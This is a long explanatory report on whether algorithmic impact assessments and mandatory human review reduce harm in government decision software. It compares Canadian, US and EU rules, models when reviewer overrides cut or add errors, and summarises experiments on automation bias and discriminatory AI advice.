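# Whether Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Mandated Human Review Reduce Harm in Government Use of AI

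## What the two safeguards are and where governments require them

Governments use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or bail, and which address the police visit. The two usual safeguards against wrong or unfair software are algorithmic impact assessments and human review. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured document that describes a system's purpose, its likely harms and the safeguards around it. Officials usually complete it before launch. Human review requires a person to examine the software's output before or after it affects someone. Canada requires federal departments to use both safeguards. The United States has similar but looser requirements for its agencies. The European Union has put versions of both into law, though some provisions will not apply until the end of 2027.

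Suppose a woman claims unemployment benefit. Software compares the income she declared with payroll records, finds a gap and rates her claim as highly likely to be fraudulent. The agency stops her payments while it investigates. She did nothing wrong. The gap appeared because the payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name.

Officials would have done the impact assessment months earlier, while designing the system. A good assessment would have required them to find out how often payroll records are matched to the wrong person, how long a claimant can go without money, and how she could object. Any fix they then made to the matching would protect every later claimant. Human review happens once the system has flagged a claimant. A caseworker looks at the flag and the file and decides whether to stop her payments, or an official hears her appeal after they have stopped. Reviewers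 can help only the claimant whose case they review, but they may notice a problem that nobody foresaw at the design stage.

### Canada: a questionnaire with a score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or produce assessments used in those decisions. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests.

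According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, as with software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction. It also covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. It also excludes national security systems, as well as systems from before April 2020 unless a department has since changed them significantly.

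A department with a system in scope fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the second version. As of May 2026 the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers add up to at most 169 points. Data carries the most weight (55 points), followed by the impact on people (52), the project (22), the system (17) and the algorithm (15), while a single question on the type of decision carries 8. The mitigation answers, on matters such as consultation, bias checks, audit trails and appeals, add up to at most 77. They have no effect on the score until a department reaches 80% of that maximum, at which point it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final percentage puts the system in one of four levels, and the 2023 text of the directive attached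 these duties to each:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | Documentation | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Documentation and courses | Deputy head of the department |
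| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must also post a plain-language notice that software is involved. At the higher levels, it must give anyone who loses a benefit an individual explanation, not just a general one on a website.

A fraud-scoring system with 95 of 169 risk points scores 56%, which places it at Level III, where a human must make every final decision. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, the risk score drops to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, where the software may decide alone. Good answers on the assessment can therefore remove the requirement for human review. This might be sensible if the mitigation works, but the points depend on what officials write about their measures before launch, when there are no results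 from live cases to check them against.

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk. Expert reviewers check the answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells them to start by validating the answers and confirming the impact level. But review is required only from Level II, so a system placed at Level I because of wrong answers does not have to be reviewed.

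The directive has changed since 2023. The Government of Canada's consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every human override, and use those records to correct the system. The override records are important for judging whether review reduces harm, because without them a department cannot tell whether its reviewers catch anything. The draft also proposed that humans at Levels III and IV review outputs for "accuracy and appropriateness", which requires more than signing them. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports that older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended directive.

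### The United States: minimum practices and the "principal basis" test

American federal rules sort uses of AI into those that need extra safeguards and those that do not, without assigning a score. In 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-24-10, which applied extra safeguards to "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. On 3 April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced that memorandum and merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. The term means AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet that test, including bail and parole risk scores, the identification of criminal suspects,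 risk assessments of asylum seekers, decisions on benefits, and the detection of fraud against government services.

For high-impact AI, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor the system for harm once it is running
- train the people who operate it
- ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"
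- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- take feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment must cover the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but the memorandum does not require them to publish the assessments. The seven practices also do not include a general duty to tell people that AI played a part in a decision about them. The American text is also weaker than the Canadian one on human review, because it never requires a human to make the final decision and leaves each agency to work out what "suitable" oversight is.

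The minimum practices apply when an AI system's output is a "principal basis" for a decision. They clearly apply if a fraud flag stops a claimant's payments by itself. If a caseworker reads the flag alongside the claimant's bank statements and a letter from her employer, the agency can determine in writing that the flag is not a principal basis, and none of the seven practices is then compulsory. A caseworker's involvement is not enough to exempt the system, because the Office of Management and Budget says AI can count as high-impact with or without human oversight. Whether the agency's determination is correct depends on whether caseworkers actually weigh the other documents or mostly go along with the flag. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. An agency that underestimates this bias will put systems in the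 wrong category.

An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice after finding, in writing, that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer has certified them, and the agency should let people opt out "when possible". A trial of the fraud software on a few thousand real claimants could therefore be exempt from the American minimum practices, while Canada would require a published assessment first. The American definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the memorandum would not cover a crude income formula that wrongly stopped thousands of payments. The Canadian directive covers rule-based systems that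 replace or assist an official's judgment.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply. As written, this is the strictest duty in any of these regimes, but enforcement is left to the budget office. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it to challenge a decision to stop her payments.

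### Europe: from a human in the chain to a human who can intervene

European law began with human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits in principle certain decisions made without human involvement. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) lists three conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated data processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A decision about a social benefit granted by law has legal effects, so automatically stopping someone's unemployment payments would qualify. The prohibition has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that need such decisions, and for decisions authorised by a law that includes safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the last exception.

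Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency that has a caseworker approve each flag can argue that the article does not apply. *When is a decision automated* describes governments arguing that a tool does not take the final decision, gives the British visa algorithm as an example, and responds that people's rights can still suffer.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score in a benefits case could count as the decision even if a caseworker signs the letter. Like the American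 test, the court's test depends on how heavily people rely on the score.

Regulators have since tried to define meaningful human review. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises July 2025 guidance that requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, makes most solely automated decisions lawful by default, provided people are informed about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Critics fear that the Act's new test of "meaningful human involvement" will encourage token reviewers.

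The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 by requiring, in its Article 14, that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) lists what an overseer must be able to do: know the system's strengths and weaknesses, guard against automation bias, interpret the system's results properly, reject or reverse them, and switch the system off. Draft guidelines from the European Commission add that putting a person in the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Article 22 tests whether a human was part of the decision, so a caseworker who clicks "approve" on everything might satisfy it but would not be an overseer under Article 14.

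Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact of most kinds of high-risk AI before first using them. A public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms they could face, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if those harms occur. It must also notify the national market surveillance authority of the results.

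As of December 2026, neither article applies, so nobody can yet measure what the AI Act's two safeguards do. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for deciding on benefits, now start on 2 December 2027. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 14 and 27. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in service into line, according to Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software.

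### What it would mean for a safeguard to reduce harm

Compliance with all of these rules is fairly easy to check. An inspector can see whether a department posted its assessment, whether an official signed the risk acceptance, or whether a caseworker entered the final decision. Harm reduction means that the people affected face fewer wrongful decisions, smaller disparities between groups or faster correction of mistakes than they would if the same system handled the same cases without the safeguard. If a fraud model plus a caseworker makes fewer mistakes than the old paper process, that doesn't show that the caseworker reduced harm, because the improvement may come entirely from the model.

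The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, makes a similar distinction. EDPS (2025) contrasts meaningful oversight with a procedural formality, and defines effective oversight as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes". In a checklist eight months later, EDPS (2026) suggested that organisations track the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides, which can lead to very different conclusions about oversight.

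Suppose the software flags 500 claims for fraud and 200 of the flags are wrong. Caseworkers override 100 flags, an override rate of 20%. If 80 of those overrides clear innocent claimants, the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct) is 40%, and the number of people who wrongly lose their payments falls from 200 to 120. If the caseworkers had instead picked 100 flags at random, the override rate would still be 20%, but they would have cleared only about 40 innocent people and let about 60 real frauds through.

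Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. Suppose the 200 wrong flags fall equally on two ethnic groups, and caseworkers catch 60 errors in one group but only 20 in the other. Wrongful stops drop to 120, but 40 now fall on the first group and 80 on the second, a gap that didn't exist before the review. The speed of correction matters too. An appeal that restores the money in ten days and one that takes a year correct the same error, but the second claimant may have lost her home by then.

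The ideal study would run one system on comparable cases with and without the safeguard, and then establish who had suffered a wrongful decision. Laboratory experiments come closest, because researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many the participants catch. But they cannot easily recreate a real caseload, pressure from a manager to clear it, or the boredom of a second year in the job. Trials with working officials include those conditions, but many compare officials who have an algorithm with officials who do not, which tests the algorithm rather than the review. It is also often impossible to establish which decisions were wrong, since nobody learns, for example, whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court.

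Logs of overrides and appeals cover many more decisions, but they record disagreements, and as the example shows, a disagreement may not be a correction. Appeals are also biased because they come only from people who knew they could object and had the energy to do it. Official inquiries can reconstruct step by step how a safeguard failed, using documents and testimony that no outside researcher could get. But governments tend to hold inquiries after disasters, so their findings give little idea of how often the same safeguard works.

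Impact assessments record what officials foresaw and promised. To link an assessment to less harm, a researcher has to find a change that officials made to the system because of it. The most successful assessment, one that led a department to drop a bad system, may never have been published. Auditors with access to the files can learn more. Some check the paperwork, which measures compliance. Others rerun the system on real cases and count its wrong results, which measures harm directly. To show how much harm the safeguard prevented, they also need a count with the safeguard switched off.

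## How review and assessment could prevent harm, and when they cannot

Governments that require human review assume that a reviewer can tell whether an output is wrong. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot, and that requiring review helps governments defend systems they should have fixed or dropped.

### Green's case against relying on review

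Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. They included 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scoring in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep the discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means reviewers can disagree with the output, understand the system and weigh other evidence.

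Green then compared each approach with research on how people use algorithms. A ban on "solely" automated decisions has little effect, because most high-stakes systems already leave the final decision to a person. Discretion to override an algorithm does not guarantee good decisions either, because people tend to use it in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often override recommendations to release defendants. Measures meant to make review "meaningful" also have limits. Explanations of an output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green cited an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff overrode many erroneous risk scores.

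Green argues that requiring human review gives false comfort if the review doesn't work. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of rearrest, because they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. And when something goes wrong, an agency can blame the caseworker who approved the output, even though the agency's leaders chose the software.

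These cases show officials using human review to defend a system, but not that they would have dropped the system without that defence. This part of the argument is therefore harder to establish than the part about reviewers' abilities. It also doesn't depend on reviewers doing their job badly. Green thinks that some systems, such as accurate tools for mass surveillance, would be unjust even with perfect reviewers, and that having those reviewers would make the systems harder to oppose.

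Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before launch, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the software is reliable. If it plans to have staff check the outputs, it would also need evidence that they can do so, from experiments with lay people and then with the staff. None of the policies in the survey required such a test. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had to approve its departments' surveillance technology since 2018. Green offers no evidence that the whole procedure reduces harm. It resembles an impact assessment, with the added power to reject the plan, and an agency could also complete it as a formality.

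Others think review can work under the right conditions. The EDPS lists four, taken from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. A fraud team judged by how many payments it stops would fail the last condition. The EDPS calls these conditions necessary, but they may not be enough.

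### When review lowers the number of errors

Whether review helps depends on two kinds of override: those that correct a wrong output and those that spoil a right one. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of right outputs that reviewers wrongly reverse. In a yes-or-no decision, total errors fall only if

e·c > (1 − e)·f

Suppose software recommends stopping 10,000 benefit payments and 500 of those recommendations (5%) are wrong. Reviewers who catch 40% of the errors correct 200. If they also reverse 2% of the 9,500 right recommendations, they add 190 errors, and the total falls from 500 to 490. If they reverse 3%, they add 285, and the total rises to 585. At this catch rate, review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers reverse less than about 2.1% of the right recommendations.

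Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right. In the first case 200 of 390 overrides were right, and in the second 200 of 485. An agency could estimate this share by rechecking a sample of its overrides, without knowing how often the software is wrong.

The better the software, the harder it is for reviewers to help. With an error rate of 1% and the same catch rate, reviewers would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly reversed more than about 0.4% of the correct outputs. The underlying problem, described in Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is that organisations install a system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it.

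Three common habits affect the numbers in the formula:

- **Automation bias** lowers the catch rate. A caseworker may follow a wrong flag although the claimant's real payslips are in the file, or miss a problem because the software raised no alert.
- **Algorithm aversion**, which means rejecting algorithmic advice that is correct, raises the share of right outputs that reviewers reverse.
- **Selective adherence** means following the advice when it matches what one already believes and ignoring it otherwise. A caseworker who thinks that one ethnic group cheats more will question fewer flags against its members, so the catch rate will be lower for that group.

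Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. In the example with 585 errors, 300 honest claimants lose their money instead of 500, while 285 people keep money they are not entitled to. If a wrongful stop is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, the weighted harm falls from 1,000 to 885 even though the number of errors rises. In bail cases, review can instead add the more harmful kind of error, as when a judge overrides a correct recommendation to release someone and that person stays in jail needlessly. How much worse one error is than another is a political judgement, and an agency that never makes it cannot tell its reviewers which mistakes to watch for.

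### What reviewers need

An agency can give its reviewers independent information, time, authority and feedback. The table applies the formula to the same 10,000 recommendations to show what can happen when one of these is missing.

| What reviewers do | Catch rate | Right outputs reversed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every case well | 40% | 2% | 200 | 190 | 490 |
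| Override 5% of cases blindly | 5% | 5% | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Examine a quarter and approve the rest | 10% | 0.5% | 50 | about 48 | about 498 |
| Approve everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Grow too suspicious of the software | 40% | 3% | 200 | 285 | 585 |

Reviewers who see only the software's score have nothing to check it against. Unless they know where the software tends to fail, they will override right and wrong outputs at the same rate. In this example, that nearly doubles the errors, so approving everything would do less damage. Reviewers need independent information, such as bank statements or a call to the employer. The EDPS also suggests having them record their own judgement before they see the output.

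Reviewers who lack time do less good and less harm. If they can examine only a quarter of the cases and approve the rest, a review that would have reduced errors by ten reduces them by only two or three, while the agency still pays the reviewers' salaries.

Reviewers without authority may spot an error but be unable to act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too much work and too little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

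Reviewers who get no feedback cannot learn whether their overrides were right, so their rate of reversing correct outputs may rise from 2% to 3% without their noticing. Reviewers also become less alert when errors are rare. The EDPS describes a partial remedy used in airport security, where software inserts fake images of threats into the X-ray queue and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. A benefits agency could plant test cases in the same way, using wrong recommendations to measure how many errors reviewers catch and correct ones to measure how often they reverse needlessly. Later sections report catch rates from experiments and override rates from systems in use.

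### Which cases reach a reviewer

Few agencies can carefully review every case, so they often send reviewers only some of them. Review can more easily reduce total errors when the selected cases include a high share of wrong outputs. In the earlier example of 500 fraud flags, 40% of the flags were wrong, so reviewers who caught 40% of those errors could wrongly clear up to 27% of the real frauds before total errors rose. But reviewers cannot correct errors in cases they never see. If half of the wrong outputs bypass review, catching 40% of the rest corrects only 20% of all wrong outputs.

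A common way to select cases for human review is to pick the outputs the software is least confident about. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested such a rule on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which sorted 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. Yorke compared eight set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. Each agreed with human coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. The rule sent every output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a reviewer, which meant between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up.

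With the default set-up, the rule selected 36% of outputs for review, and Yorke's accuracy figures imply that these included about two thirds of the wrong ones. When the model was instructed to reason step by step before answering, the rule selected only 0.9%, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected no more than 3% of the errors. This may be partly because the score in that set-up did not measure confidence in the final answer. The task was also harmless, and no reviewers took part. Still, an agency that used the second set-up could truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain output, even if most errors were never reviewed.

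Reviewing a random sample of decisions avoids relying on the software's confidence. However, the EDPS notes that reviewers usually check sampled decisions after they have taken effect, and that people outside the sample get no protection unless the agency uses the findings to fix the system.

### Assessment as a chain

An impact assessment prevents harm only if five things happen in turn. The assessment rules have to cover the system. Officials have to do the assessment before launch, while they can still change the design. The assessment has to find the problem. Someone then has to change the system in response, and the change has to last through software updates, budget cuts and new managers.

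Suppose 100 systems would each cause serious harm, and each of five steps to prevent it succeeds 80% of the time. The rules would cover 80 systems, and officials would assess 64 of them in time, find the problem in 51, change 41, and keep the change in 33. The process would therefore prevent the harm in only a third of the systems. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, it would prevent the harm in 59.

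The steps are unlikely to be equally reliable. If their success rates were 90%, 80%, 50%, 50% and 80%, only 14 of the 100 systems would end up safer. Extending the rules to every system would raise that to 16, while ensuring that every finding led to a change would raise it to 29. These numbers are invented, but they show why wider coverage may achieve little if agencies ignore what their assessments find.

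Problems are hard to find partly because assessments measure stand-ins for harm. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithmic assessments with older kinds. An environmental assessment estimates the pollutants in a river, although the harm that matters is illness among people who drink from it. An assessment of fraud software might similarly report a false positive rate of 2%, which is the same whether the people wrongly flagged can live on savings or lose their homes.

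Assessors also cannot easily know what they have missed, since the usual way to find out is another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress" and recommend bringing in more kinds of expertise, including that of the people affected. According to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, assessors working before launch must rely on earlier uses, tests and design records, while later assessors can study the system's consequences. An agency that assesses a system only once, before launch, will therefore miss problems that arise from how its staff use it.

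### Changing the institution

The chain treats an assessment as a prediction that somebody acts on. Some scholars think its main value is its effect on the organisation. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, distinguishes two goals. One is to make developers think about harm early enough to change the design. The other is to leave a record of what they decided and tested, which outsiders can use to hold them to account and to write better rules. Selbst expects the first goal to succeed only in organisations that already care about more than compliance. The record can be useful even when developers are reluctant. Selbst also predicts that keeping such records may change a profession's culture over time, but does not measure this effect.

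Metcalf and colleagues place more weight on power, arguing that an assessment creates accountability only if it goes to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can order changes or provide a remedy. An agency that approves its own assessment lacks such a forum and can gradually decide for itself what counts as compliance. They also repeat a criticism made in Canada of that country's scored questionnaire, which at the time did not require departments to explain how a system worked.

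Assessments can become paperwork. Selbst draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how American employers responded to vague anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up diversity offices and training courses, many of them with little substance, and judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance whether or not workplaces had become fairer. Environmental assessment is also a discouraging precedent, because the US law behind it had ambitious goals but the Supreme Court reduced it to a duty to follow a procedure.

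Selbst writes mainly about private companies, but notes that public agencies also reinterpret rules to suit their main mission. A benefits agency told to cut fraud could easily judge its software by the money it saves. An assessor there might record the risk of wrongly stopping payments, propose a training course and let the launch go ahead. The assessment would be complete, but the same claimants would still lose their payments.

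Even a weak assessment can be useful if outsiders can read it, which is one advantage of Canada's duty to publish over the American rules. Publicity sometimes leads to change even when nobody has the power to order it. Metcalf and colleagues cite Gender Shades, an independent 2018 audit which found that commercial face-analysis software was least accurate on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found that the products named in the audit were significantly less biased than products it had not covered. Those companies could lose customers, but a claimant cannot switch to another benefits agency, so publicity about an agency's software has to work through courts, journalists and legislators.

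## Laboratory experiments on people checking algorithmic advice

### Discriminatory software and the people checking it

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would correct a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants who worked with the discriminatory AI followed its advice as often as others followed the advice of a fair one.

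The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict how well an applicant would perform. The "fair" AI used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

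Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with the generic AI had a good chance of noticing its bias, because the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, with plus signs beside "male" and minus signs beside "female". The researchers had also warned them that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

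Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. Removing gender from the software therefore reduced discrimination. The biased version's bias still affected people's choices, even though they had been warned about it and could overrule the software.

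The Joint Research Centre has described how much people relied on the AI in two ways that seem to conflict but both fit the data. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues say that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases. The project's web page, EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), says that they "largely ignored AI advice". Choosing at random between two applicants would match the AI's advice half the time, and the professionals picked the applicant it recommended only about 55% of the time, even when that applicant's grade was two points higher. The advice had little effect on any single choice, but it pushed in the same direction every time, which was enough to turn an overall preference for women into a preference for men.

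Ignoring the advice also cost the participants money. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but participants who had an AI's advice earned no more than those without it.

In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants who said they preferred a certain type of applicant chose that type more often, but their preferences had the same influence whether they had advice from the fair AI, advice from the generic AI or no advice. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own prejudices.

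An experiment at the University of Washington found that biased advice had a much stronger effect. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 Americans to shortlist candidates for jobs drawn from 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each shortlist, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified. Each participant drew up one shortlist without AI, then three with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

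The table gives the estimated share of shortlists on which white candidates outnumbered those from the other group.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

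When the AI's bias was moderate, participants reproduced it almost exactly. When it was severe, they resisted a little but still followed it in 85% to 91% of cases. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. For high-status jobs, their choices shifted about 45 percentage points towards non-white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

The two experiments' results probably differ because the Washington participants had less reason to disagree with the AI. The candidates were equally qualified, so the AI's advice broke a tie, and nobody had warned participants about the bias. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. Everyone recommended was qualified, so no single recommendation was a mistake, and the discrimination became clear only when the researchers compared hundreds of shortlists. Similarly,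 a caseworker who reviews fraud flags one at a time may notice that a flag is wrong, but she cannot tell from one file that the software flags one ethnic group too often, because detecting that requires someone to analyse the outputs together.

Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test, which some employers use in bias training. It is a sorting exercise of about five minutes that, in this study, measured how quickly people linked racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took the test before shortlisting chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. This is weak evidence for the remedy, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The 13% figure also covers all the shortlists, including those drawn up without AI, so the test may have changed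 how people thought about race rather than how well they checked advice.

### Which advice people follow and which they correct

Green's case against relying on human review drew partly on experiments that Green and Yiling Chen ran in 2019. Lay people estimated, with an algorithm's help, the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants followed the algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk. Their predictions were also less accurate than the algorithm's, even though they could see its advice.

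Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public administration in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, and the researchers concluded there was no automation bias. This test is narrower than one of whether people accept wrong outputs, since participants might have trusted both sources too much.

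The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence, meaning they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so replacing an agency's software with human advisers would not solve the problem.

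Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, had just made officials more aware of discrimination by algorithms. If so, officials can learn to avoid selective adherence, but the experiment cannot show how long the lesson lasts. This result and the Joint Research Centre's results also suggest that selective adherence is less widespread than the experiments with lay people imply.

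People also correct the wrong outputs for reasons other than prejudice. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and a recommended prediction from either a statistical model or another person. By design, the two sources gave almost identical recommendations. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically counted as their answer. The other 184 could change it.

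Participants who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, but their changes made the predictions slightly less accurate. The average error was 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when nobody could intervene. They changed 60% of the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the more accurate ones. Their changes to the least accurate quarter averaged 9.6 percentiles. Even if all of these had been in the right direction, the resulting predictions would still have been wrong by at least 16 percentiles on average.

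This happened because the reviewers had the same nine facts as the statistical model. The model makes its largest errors on unusual pupils, such as one who does far better than the profile suggests, and the reviewers could not tell from the profile which pupils were unusual. A benefits caseworker who sees only the data that the software used would have the same difficulty.

The option to intervene did make people more willing to use the model. They chose its advice over another person's in 66% of cases when they had to accept the result, and this rose by seven percentage points when they could change it. Being able to change the result also made them more confident in their predictions, although those predictions were less accurate, which supports Green's worry about false comfort.

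### Judging before seeing the advice

In most government systems, reviewers see the software's output first and then confirm or change it. The output can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. To prevent this, the European Data Protection Supervisor suggests that reviewers record their own judgement first.

Agudo and colleagues tested the idea in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. In the first, 150 people from Spain read witness statements and judged three defendants. They also saw a fictitious AI's rating of how likely each defendant was to be guilty. The first two ratings were right, but the third contradicted the evidence. For example, the AI might rate a defendant as probably guilty when all seven statements suggested innocence. Half of the participants saw the rating before giving their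 judgement, and the other half saw it afterwards.

Across the two experiments, wrong ratings made people's judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw the rating before making a judgement. The effect of order is partly a result of the design, because a rating cannot affect a judgement that someone has already recorded. Agencies need to know whether reviewers keep to a correct judgement after the software disagrees with them.

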